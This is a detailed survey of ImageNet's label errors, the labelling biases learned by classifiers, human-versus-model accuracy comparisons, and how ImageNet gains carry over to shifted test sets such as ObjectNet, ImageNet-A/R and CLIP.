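The bottom row of the table shows that the original labels, judged by ReaL, are right 90.02% of the time, less often than BiT-L or Noisy Student. Beyer and colleagues confirmed this by looking only at pictures where the model and the original label disagreed and ReaL accepted just one of them. Early networks lost most of these comparisons, and the newest ones won most.

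### The unbiased oracle

To find out whether models had learned ImageNet's choice of label, Beyer and colleagues imagined a model that recognises every object but has no idea which one ImageNet would name. They called it the unbiased oracle. It picks one of the valid labels at random, so its expected accuracy on a class is

oracle accuracy = average of 1 / (number of valid labels) over the pictures in the class

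The calculation leaves out pictures whose original label is not among their ReaL labels. If a picture shows a desktop computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle has a one in four chance of naming the computer. It scores 29.9% on the class "desktop computer" because more than three quarters of the pictures in that class also contain the other three objects.

| Class | Unbiased oracle | VGG-16 | Noisy Student |
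|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 97.6% |
| Cucumber | 74.2% | 70.5% | 93.2% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Swing | 87.5% | 72.0% | 100% |

Noisy Student predicts "desktop computer" for 71% of the pictures. The oracle already identifies every object in them, so the network's advantage must come from some clue about which object gave the picture its label. The label was usually the search term that found the picture, and photographs found by searching for "desktop computer" may differ from those found by searching for "monitor", for example in how much of the desk they include. The training pictures were labeled in the same way, so a network can learn such clues from over a million examples.

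Beyer and colleagues repeated the comparison for 253 classes in which the oracle scores below 90%, leaving out closely related animals. They sorted each model's class accuracies from lowest to highest, and the best models' accuracies were above the oracle's across the whole range. They concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labelling.

Models could also beat a random choice without having learned anything peculiar to ImageNet, simply by picking the most prominent object, if that is usually the one ImageNet names. Such a model should do badly on the 650 pictures in which most workers disagreed with ImageNet about the main object. Tsipras and colleagues found that on these pictures, models still gave the ImageNet label far more often than a random choice among the objects would.

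Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with the pickelhaube, a spiked Prussian helmet. In pictures labelled "pickelhaube", people tend to see a military uniform as the main object, but models still predict "pickelhaube". They have probably learned that pictures with this label often contain uniforms, while pictures labelled "military uniform" rarely contain the helmet. Predicting the rarer object works well on ImageNet and might also suit a person searching for photographs of such helmets, but it would work poorly in a program meant to identify the main object in a picture.

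Beyer and colleagues also found a result consistent with learned labelling habits when they trained a ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the training set, ten times as long as usual. Its accuracy on the original labels hardly changed, from 76.0% to 75.9%, but its ReaL accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.6%, meaning that it got worse at naming what was in the pictures.

They then removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels BiT-L disagreed with, and let the network score each class separately so that several could be right at once. After 900 passes, this network reached 78.5% on the original labels and 84.1% on ReaL. Removing the pictures prevented longer training from reducing accuracy. With that change alone, ReaL accuracy rose from 82.8% after 90 passes to 83.3% after 900, whereas with separate scores alone it fell from 83.0% to 82.7%.

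More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set in 2026, the corrections raised the score of the strongest model trained on ImageNet's labels by only 0.05 points, while multimodal language models gained five to six points.

### Searching for wrong labels

Because relabelling everything is expensive, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model to find suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets and paid people to check only those. Their method, confident learning, requires a model's predicted probabilities for images it was not trained on, and for ImageNet they used a ResNet-50.

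The method first calculates how confident the model usually is about each class. For class j, the threshold is

t(j) = average probability that the model gives to j, over all pictures labelled j

A picture with a label other than j is suspicious if the model gives j a probability of at least t(j). For example, if pictures labelled "scorpion" get an average probability of 70% for that class, then t(scorpion) is 70%, and a picture labelled "tick" that gets 80% for "scorpion" is probably a mislabelled scorpion. Each class needs its own threshold because a probability of 40% may be high for a difficult class and low for an easy one. The number of suspicious pictures gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The method then flags that many pictures, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeds that of the given label.

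Northcutt and colleagues flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as possible label errors. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each image alongside examples of the given class and of the class the model suggested. The workers did not know which class was which, and could choose either, both or neither. The team counted a label as an error unless at least three workers chose the given class alone.

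| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| The given label is right | 2,524 |
| The suggested label is right | 1,428 |
| Both labels are right | 597 |
| Neither label is right | 293 |
| The workers could not agree | 598 |

The last four rows add up to 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set. To see how many errors the search had missed, three of the researchers and an experienced labeller examined 934 flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones. They looked up unfamiliar classes and spent about 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%.

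That figure includes images for which both the given label and a second label are correct. These make up more than half of the problems among the unflagged images. If these are excluded, the experts rejected 6.9% of the unflagged labels and 28.3% of the flagged ones. Since about one image in nine was flagged, this implies that roughly 9% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong.

Other estimates are close to this. According to ReaL, 10% of the original labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives 15.7%, also based on ReaL, but that figure includes the pictures for which no label passed. Volkov and colleagues estimated about 12%. ImageNet's makers had found only 0.3% of labels wrong when they checked their own work.

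MNIST has far fewer label errors. Northcutt and colleagues applied the same search to its 10,000 test digits and confirmed only 15. A model that read every digit correctly could therefore score about 99.85%. On ImageNet, a model that recognised everything would be marked wrong on about one picture in ten because of wrong labels, and on more where it had to choose among several valid labels. A score of 90% on ImageNet may therefore be as close to the highest achievable score as 99.8% is on MNIST.

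### Rankings on the corrected images

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 models with and without the errors they had found. The ranking stayed the same on the whole validation set, but it almost reversed on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label.

| Model | Agrees with the wrong label | Agrees with the corrected label | Rank on wrong labels | Rank on corrected labels |
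|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 68.3% | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-152 | 15.3% | 70.5% | 5 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |

NASNet-large, the best model on these images according to the original labels, reproduced the wrong label three times as often as ResNet-18, a much smaller network. Luck could not explain this, since there are 999 other classes. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning patterns in the labels, including patterns in the errors. Researchers may have encouraged this by choosing designs that scored well on the faulty labels.

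The high rank of ResNet-18 on the corrected labels is weaker evidence. A ResNet-50 flagged the suspicious images and generated every suggested correction, so the corrected labels may favour networks that tend to make similar predictions. Size also cannot be the whole explanation, because two trained versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries ranked second and 28th.

Some corrections are also wrong. The workers confirmed "scorpion" for a picture labelled "tick", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. The experts rejected both labels more often than the workers did.

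These images are too few to change the overall ranking, making up 2.9% of the validation set once the images without a clear label are removed. Northcutt and colleagues calculated, by discarding correctly labelled images at random, that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share rose to about 9%. They concluded that people working with messier data than ImageNet should correct their test labels before choosing a model, and that a smaller model might be the better choice.

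### Fitting the labels and fitting the pictures

Adaptive overfitting and learning ImageNet's labelling habits both raise a model's score above its real ability. The gain from adaptive overfitting disappears on new pictures from the same source. Labelling habits occur throughout the dataset, so the gain from learning them remains on new pictures labelled in the same way. For example, if photographs that show a helmet and a uniform nearly always have the label "pickelhaube", a model that has learned this will score higher on those new pictures too.

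Northcutt and colleagues say what they found is not overfitting "in the classical sense". They do not determine how much of it comes from errors in the training labels and how much from tuning on the validation set.

A secret test set, a limit on submissions or an algorithm like the Ladder can help prevent overfitting to the test sample, but a model can still learn labelling habits from the training set alone. A larger test set would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

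The two problems also need different experiments. Adaptive overfitting can be detected by testing models on new pictures labelled by the old procedure, as in ImageNetV2, whereas detecting labelling habits requires relabelling the old pictures by a new procedure, as in ReaL. Recht and colleagues' finding that gains on ImageNet carried over in full to ImageNetV2 is therefore compatible with Beyer and colleagues' finding that only half of later gains carried over to ReaL.

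The labels help explain why all models did worse on ImageNetV2. Anzaku and colleagues point out that more of its pictures have several valid labels, 34.4% compared with 30.0% for ImageNet in samples of 1,000 that Shankar and colleagues had examined closely. They therefore took as many of a model's top guesses as a picture has valid labels and checked how many were right. The gap between the two sets was much smaller by this measure for the 315 models they tested. Shankar and colleagues still measured a drop of five to eight points in multi-label accuracy, so pictures with several valid labels explain only part of the drop. This explanation may also overlap with that of Engstrom and colleagues, since workers may be less likely to select a picture in which the object is hard to spot.

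### Is ImageNet still useful?

Beyer and colleagues answered the question in their title, "Are we done with ImageNet?", with "Yes, and no". They thought the original labels were near the end of their usefulness, but that the same pictures with ReaL labels could measure progress for the foreseeable future. They had asked raters to examine the remaining errors of various models, and the better models made fewer clear mistakes under either set of labels. Raters also judged far fewer of the errors to be correct answers under ReaL than under the original labels.

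Tsipras and colleagues agreed that progress was real, but they were less confident that new labels from ordinary workers would be enough. Their workers accepted the best models' answers almost as often as ImageNet's own labels. When people cannot tell a model's answers from ImageNet's labels, their judgements cannot be used to determine whether a further gain comes from better recognition or a closer fit to ImageNet's quirks.

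Shankar and colleagues were the most optimistic and saw substantial room for improvement. They recommended multi-label accuracy, with separate scores for dogs, other animals and objects. Their labelers had trained for the task and written a 400-page guide to the classes. This preparation partly answers Tsipras and colleagues' concern, but it is hard to repeat for every benchmark.

These studies disagree mostly about who can supply better labels. They don't suggest that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 was an illusion, but they give little reason to trust a gain of half a percentage point near 90% accuracy on the original labels. Volkov and colleagues note that the 2012 labels were still the ones in general use in 2026.

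## People against models, and the mistakes that remain

Even a person who recognised every object would disagree with many of ImageNet's labels, so researchers have to measure human accuracy rather than assume it is 100%. For years, the usually quoted human error rate was about 5%, a figure that came from one man.

### One man's 5.1%

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test picture next to the names of all 1,000 classes, with 13 training pictures for each, and let a person make five guesses. Untrained people found this extremely hard. Their most common error was overlooking a class because they did not know it was on the list.

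Andrej Karpathy, a member of the Stanford lab that ran the contest, wrote the web page. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) recalls that other labellers got 13% to 15% of pictures wrong even when the list contained only about 100 classes. He ended up doing the job himself. He practised on 500 validation images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about a minute each. His top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. In nearly half of those errors, the annotator had not considered the right class.

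Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet was probably real. He misclassified 46 images that GoogLeNet got right, while GoogLeNet misclassified 72 that he got right. That is a difference of 26, and by Yadav and Bottou's test for two models scored on the same images, 19 would have been enough to be statistically significant.

Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. Of Karpathy's 76 errors, 28 were confusions between similar species or breeds, and in another 18 he had not thought of the correct class. GoogLeNet confused similar species or breeds only seven times, but it missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, such as an ant on a flower stem. Karpathy missed none for that reason. Photo filters, drawings and toy versions of objects also caused errors for GoogLeNet but almost none for Karpathy.

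### The claims of 2015

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by the Microsoft team that later built ResNet, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the hidden test images. The team believed this was the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge. Eckel wrote in *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, on the company's website, that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the contest's objects. Google's researchers made a similar claim for their system, which had a 4.8% error rate. When ResNet won the contest that December, Microsoft said its accuracy matched and sometimes exceeded human level.

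The evidence for the February claim was thin. A lead of 0.16 points over Karpathy is two or three of his 1,500 pictures, and the 95% margin of error on his score is about 1.1 points either way. Microsoft had also averaged the answers of six networks, and its best single network had a 5.71% error on the validation images. ResNet's 3.57% was outside the margin, but Karpathy's optimistic estimate of his own error rate without silly mistakes was about 3%.

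The Microsoft researchers made more cautious claims than those in the announcements. They wrote that their result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday things. Their system made no top-5 errors in 113 classes, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

### Five trained people

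Shankar and colleagues made a more thorough comparison in 2019 and 2020. They scored people and models by multi-label accuracy, with one guess per picture. The five people they tested were all co-authors, because the team found it difficult to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of pictures.

Three of the five had relabelled the 40,683 pictures from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, then stayed away from the data for six months so they would forget the labels. In October 2019 all five began training on other validation images, with immediate feedback and special exercises on dogs, insects, monkeys and other difficult groups. A competition judge with 20 years of experience also helped them with the dogs.

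The test consisted of 1,000 pictures from each set, shuffled together. The labellers could consult their written guide and 100 training pictures per class. They typically spent 26 seconds on a picture, but some pictures took up to 40 minutes, and the whole test took a typical labeller 36 hours.

| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
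|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

FixRes, the best model, had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Its margin of error on ImageNet overlapped with labeller E's, but E was significantly better in a paired test (p = 0.037). All five people scored three to nine points higher than the models of early 2015, when claims of superhuman performance began.

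The people did much better on the 590 classes of objects than on the 410 classes of living things. The table implies that labeller E got about 95% of the living things right, while the other four scored between 85% and 92%. The FixRes model got about 96% of them right, more than any of the five people, but it did worse than all five on objects. All five labellers got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 pictures wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

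Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, no labeller's score changed by more than a point, whereas the three models' scores fell by five to eight points. The extra difficulty that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNetV2's pictures evidently made little difference to trained people, even though they had practised only on ImageNet.

The labellers helped to grade their own answers, which is an obvious weakness. No model had ever given some of these answers, so they had to be checked for validity, and all five labellers took part in the review. They were not allowed to look up what they had answered, and they also had model predictions to review for every picture. Labellers D and E had not seen the test pictures before being tested on them, and both scored higher than FixRes on both sets. A later panel, whose paper shares only one author with Shankar and colleagues', corrected the labels again, and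 E's score hardly changed.

### The 676 apparent mistakes

By 2022 the best models made so few errors that people could review them all. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) for ViT-3B, a network with three billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy. On the ImageNet images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled, its multi-label accuracy was 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

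Five reviewers studied the classes and judged each of the model's 676 mistakes. They dismissed 298 because the model's answer was correct, the picture was unclear, or the existing label was wrong or problematic. The other 378 were real. With these corrections, the model's accuracy rose to 97.9%.

Many valid answers were missing from the labels because Shankar and colleagues had judged only the answers that their 72 models and five people gave. A stronger model gives new answers, which all count as wrong until someone reviews them. The panel saw this again with Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging the weights of several trained networks. It had 341 apparent errors, but 198 of these were answers that nobody had reviewed. The panel ruled that 92 of those were not errors, which left 249. The review widened Greedy Soups' lead over ViT-3B from 0.2 points to 0.7. Anyone who compares a new model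 with an old one on existing multi-label annotations is therefore likely to underrate the new one.

The panel sorted ViT-3B's 378 real mistakes into four types. The examples below come from *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which later automated the sorting.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the model confuses two similar classes | 242 | It calls a French horn a cornet |
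| Out of vocabulary: the model names a class similar to an object that has no ImageNet class | 54 | It calls a butterflyfish a "rock beauty", another fish, in a picture labelled "coral reef" |
| Spurious correlation: the model is misled by something else in the picture | 52 | It answers "ski" for a ski mask in the mountains |
| Non-prototypical: the object is an unusual example of its class | 30 | It calls an odd-looking whistle "perfume" |

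The panel also judged how serious each mistake was. It called about 40% of them major, meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would not have made them. The major mistakes included bizarre answers but also many fine-grained errors, since closely related classes can still look plainly different to a person.

While looking for causes in the training data, Vasudevan and colleagues found that all 797 validation images that also occur in the training set have a different label there. A model that memorized their training labels would get all of them wrong by top-1 accuracy. These images make up 1.6% of the validation set, more than the gap between many leading models, but removing them had little effect on the model's performance.

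The panel then rescored labeller E and both models on the 1,000 ImageNet pictures from the 2019 exam, using the corrected labels:

| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Labeller E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Greedy Soups made about 14 errors and labeller E about 26, a difference large enough to pass Yadav and Bottou's test even if the two never got the same picture wrong. ViT-3B's lead of about four pictures is too small to prove anything, and so is E's lead of about one picture over Greedy Soups on objects. So by 2022 a model had beaten the best trained labeller on ImageNet, but its whole advantage came from pictures of living things.

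### ImageNet-Major

Many of the remaining errors are debatable, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of whether it is improving. Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-Major, or ImageNet-M, as a small set on which a good model should get everything right. They tested three other models with different training on the 155 pictures where ViT-3B had made a major mistake, and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models made one. They then added any valid labels that no model had proposed yet.

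ViT-3B scored zero on the 68 pictures by design, and Greedy Soups got 19 right. The best model not used to choose the pictures was a version of CoCa, a model trained on pictures and text, which got 42 right. Its top-1 accuracy on all of ImageNet was 91.0%.

Low scores on this set are hard to interpret. Most older networks, going back to AlexNet, got between 10 and 25 right, about as many as Greedy Soups did, although they are far worse at recognising objects in general. The set consists of pictures that particular strong models got wrong, which puts those models at a disadvantage. It also has only 68 pictures, so the 95% margin of error on CoCa's 62% is more than 11 points either way.

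Vasudevan and colleagues therefore advise against using the set mainly to rank models. They recommend examining each model's mistakes, which is practical with 68 pictures. A model that gets 40 right and makes only borderline errors on the rest may be more useful than one that gets 55 right and makes 13 absurd errors.

### Sorting errors by program

A panel cannot review hundreds of models. Peychev and colleagues' program follows a fixed sequence of checks, from the most excusable explanation to the least, and stops at the first that fits:

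1. It accepts answers that are equivalent to the label or include it, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
2. It accepts any other object that the multi-label annotations list for the picture.
3. It calls an error fine-grained if the answer and a valid label belong to the same group of easily confused classes. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand.
4. To find out-of-vocabulary errors, it retrieves the ten most similar training pictures. If any of them belongs to the same group as the model's answer, it asks CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to choose among related names from WordNet. The error counts as out of vocabulary if CLIP prefers a name that is not an ImageNet class.
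5. It looks the picture up in Vasudevan and colleagues' list of non-prototypical examples.
6. It blames a spurious correlation if the answer and a valid label form one of 1,019 pairs of classes that often appear together in the ReaL labels.

Whatever is left counts as an unexplained, severe failure.

The program left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes unexplained, though the panel had assigned each of those 62 to one of its four types. It agreed with the panel on 73% of the others. Peychev and colleagues looked at the 85 disagreements and thought the panel was clearly right in 32 of them. The program is good at recognising fine-grained errors, but it identified only seven of the 52 mistakes the panel had attributed to spurious correlations.

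Peychev and colleagues analyzed the errors of 962 models. As accuracy rose, a smaller share of the errors were severe failures. For objects, this share fell about three times as steeply once models passed roughly 80% top-1 accuracy. Among models with the same multi-label accuracy, those trained on more images also had a smaller share of severe errors. They conclude that top-1 accuracy understates progress but is still a useful guide to it.

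Vasudevan and colleagues found no clear sign that better models eliminate their worst errors first. Major errors made up 41% of the mistakes made by ViT-3B and 36% of those made by Greedy Soups, a difference that could be due to chance. But they compared only two models of similar strength, while the 962 models differ widely. In the study by Beyer and colleagues, the better models also made fewer clear mistakes.

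However, the program may exaggerate the trend. Its categories come from a study of two of the strongest models, so they probably fit the errors of strong models better than those of weak ones. It also treats every fine-grained error as minor, but 36 of the 68 pictures in ImageNet-Major involve fine-grained errors that people found obvious.

### Human level

When models reached "human level" depends mostly on which human they are compared with. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* gives top-5 scores for five untrained people, which ranged from 74% to 89% with a median of 81%. AlexNet scored above that median in 2012, and GoogLeNet scored above the best of the five in 2014. Models matched Karpathy in 2015 and passed labeller E in 2022, though not on objects.

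The phrase also refers to a peculiar skill, which includes naming very similar dog breeds. Few people can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, but that doesn't mean they have trouble seeing dogs. A model trained on over a million labelled pictures has a large advantage at naming such breeds. But equal scores on ImageNet do not mean equal ability on other pictures. FixRes and labeller D were within 0.2 points of each other on ImageNet and more than five points apart on ImageNetV2.

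By 2026 it had also become harder to separate human judgments from those of models, because models were helping to decide which labels were right. Kisel (2026) reports in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that annotators confirmed or used these models' answers in about half of the difficult cases. Volkov and colleagues found that people and language models working together with suitable tools currently produce the best labels achievable for a dataset of this size.

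## Whether ImageNet progress carries over to other images and tasks

A year before AlexNet, Torralba and Efros (2011) warned in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that datasets meant to represent the visual world had become "closed worlds unto themselves". Most people in their labs could match pictures to the twelve datasets they came from. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 pictures from each dataset correctly identified the source of a new picture 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

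Some of this is unsurprising, since some datasets contained street scenes and others single objects. But when Torralba and Efros gave the classifier only cars cut out of images from five datasets, it still named the source dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech 101's cars mostly appeared side-on, and many of ImageNet's were racing cars.

Torralba and Efros then trained classifiers to find cars, each on a single dataset, and tested them on the others. The average score was 53.4 out of 100 on the dataset used for training and 27.5 on the others. For the classifier trained on ImageNet, the score fell from 57.4 to 34.4. But a classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored higher on the other datasets than on ImageNet, mainly because two of them were very easy. A change in score therefore depends on both how hard the new pictures are and what the model has learned.

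They suggested several causes. Dataset makers favour certain kinds of picture, such as those a search engine returns. Photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways, and labellers disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. A program also learns what a car is from pictures without cars, and a dataset can include only a tiny part of everything that isn't a car.

Larger datasets have not removed these differences. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with three huge collections of web pictures. A modern network identified which collection a new picture came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers now use the same test in many fields, including on 15 public datasets of brain scans. However, the test shows only that datasets differ, not that a model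 trained on one will fail on another or that the best model on one will differ from the best on the other.

Whether a better ImageNet score still means better vision depends on how people use the model. They may run it on new images of the classes it was trained on, train it further for a different task, such as grading eye disease, or take only the network's design and train it from scratch on other data.

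### Harder pictures of the same classes

ImageNetV2 tested models on pictures as similar to the originals as possible. Several other test sets keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures on purpose.

People usually photograph a chair upright and in a room where chairs belong, so a model can learn to recognise the room. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, removed such clues by paying workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker followed instructions on a phone to photograph an object in one of four rooms, from one of three camera angles and at one of 50 rotations, lining it up with an animated box on the screen. Barbu and colleagues chose the room, angle and rotation at random, so none of them gave away the class. They kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. Many of the rejected photographs showed screens, because the workers didn't have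 the object.

ObjectNet has 313 classes of household objects, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those shared classes, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet was 29%. The gap between its best and worst accuracy was about 15 points across rooms, 20 across rotations and 15 across camera angles. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the most favourable conditions, most of the loss disappeared. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects, though they only had to say which objects were in the scene.

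Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy only from 29% to 39%, while on other datasets the first eight pictures per class typically add about 37 points. With 64 ObjectNet pictures per class, its accuracy reached 50%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged ImageNet's own validation images. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. Since some kinds are much worse than others, each score is relative to AlexNet's:

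corruption error = 100 × (model's error rates added over the five levels) / (AlexNet's error rates added over the five levels)

The final score is the average over the 15 kinds of damage, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged pictures. On clean pictures it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that the damage caused, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet. Newer networks did better on damaged pictures mainly because they were better at recognising objects in general.

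ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures for 200 of ImageNet's classes and deleted those that the network recognised or came close to recognising. For dragonflies, this cut 81,413 pictures to 8,925. They then limited how often the same wrong label could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand. The full set has 7,500 pictures. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, got about 2% right, although such networks score 90% or more on ordinary pictures of the same classes.

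A score of 2% reflects how the images were selected as much as how well the network performs. AlexNet scored 1.8% and a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, although they are almost 20 points apart on ImageNet. Networks with a different design had an advantage. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another, scored 28.2%.

ImageNet's makers told their workers to accept only photographs, but two further test sets consist of art. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes, collected through searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing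 Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes, found by searching Google Images for "sketch of" and the class name. Its makers added flipped and rotated copies where a class had fewer than 50 usable drawings. AlexNet recognised 12% of the drawings.

These results show that 80% accuracy on ImageNet does not mean 80% accuracy on pictures in general. They don't yet show whether choosing models by their ImageNet accuracy leads to choosing the wrong ones. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, although the gap between their accuracy on the two datasets did not close.

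### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how regular this pattern is in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained models on one kind of picture, tested them on that kind and on a different one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They used more than 3,000 models in total, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers.

On many pairs of datasets the models fell on an almost perfectly straight line once accuracies were converted to the bell-curve scale that Recht and colleagues had used for ImageNetV2:

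z(accuracy on the new pictures) = a × z(accuracy on the old pictures) + b

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The constants a and b depend on the two datasets but not on the model. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For satellite pictures, it accounted for 98.4%. In that test, the new pictures came from later years, and the score was the model's accuracy in the world region where it was least accurate.

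For several of the dataset pairs, Miller and colleagues also varied network size, training time and the amount of training data. These changes moved a model along the line but not off it. This explains how a benchmark can give a badly wrong estimate of accuracy and still be useful for research. If the line holds, any change that raises the benchmark score also raises the score on the new pictures, and a researcher doesn't need to know which new pictures matter.

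The two scores do not always follow a line. Miller and colleagues found little relation between them when models classified slides of breast tissue by whether they contained a tumour. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from the hospitals they had trained on ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than chance, to 95% accurate on samples from another hospital. The hospitals stained and scanned their samples differently. On pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on wildlife.

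Researchers had also tried to make models more accurate on new images than their ImageNet scores would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that most techniques for making models more robust did not help with images that differed naturally from ImageNet's. Techniques that helped with artificial changes, such as added noise, seldom helped with natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but even that left most of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the new images.

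Hendrycks and colleagues, who created ImageNet-R, partly disagreed. By training on distorted pictures, they cut ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. This departs from the usual relation between the two error rates, but the improvement did not extend to every kind of change. They also trained networks to identify a shop's type of business from pictures of North American shop fronts. On shops in France the error rate roughly doubled, and none of the distortions helped much. Training on distorted pictures probably makes a network rely less on texture, which helps with drawings but much less with French shop fronts.

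### How CLIP left the line

A much larger departure was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns pictures into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists, while a picture and another picture's caption get different ones. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and chooses the closest. It needs no labelled ImageNet pictures for this.

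Used in this way, the best version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, but their scores on the other test sets differed widely. The last column of the table gives the scores that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported in *CoCa* for their model, which was also not trained on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 86.3% |
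| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.7% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 90.2% |

Recht and colleagues fitted a line relating older models' accuracy on ImageNet to their accuracy on ImageNetV2. For a model with 76.2% on ImageNet, the line predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-101 is on that line, and CLIP is almost six points above it.

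Some of the other gaps overstate CLIP's advantage. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which puts other ResNets at a disadvantage. ImageNet-R contains art, such as cartoons and embroideries, which ImageNet's makers excluded but which is common on the web, so CLIP had probably seen many examples in training. Hendrycks and colleagues had already made this point about a network trained on Instagram pictures. This prior exposure matters less to users, who mostly want a model that works on cartoons and have no reason to care how it learned to.

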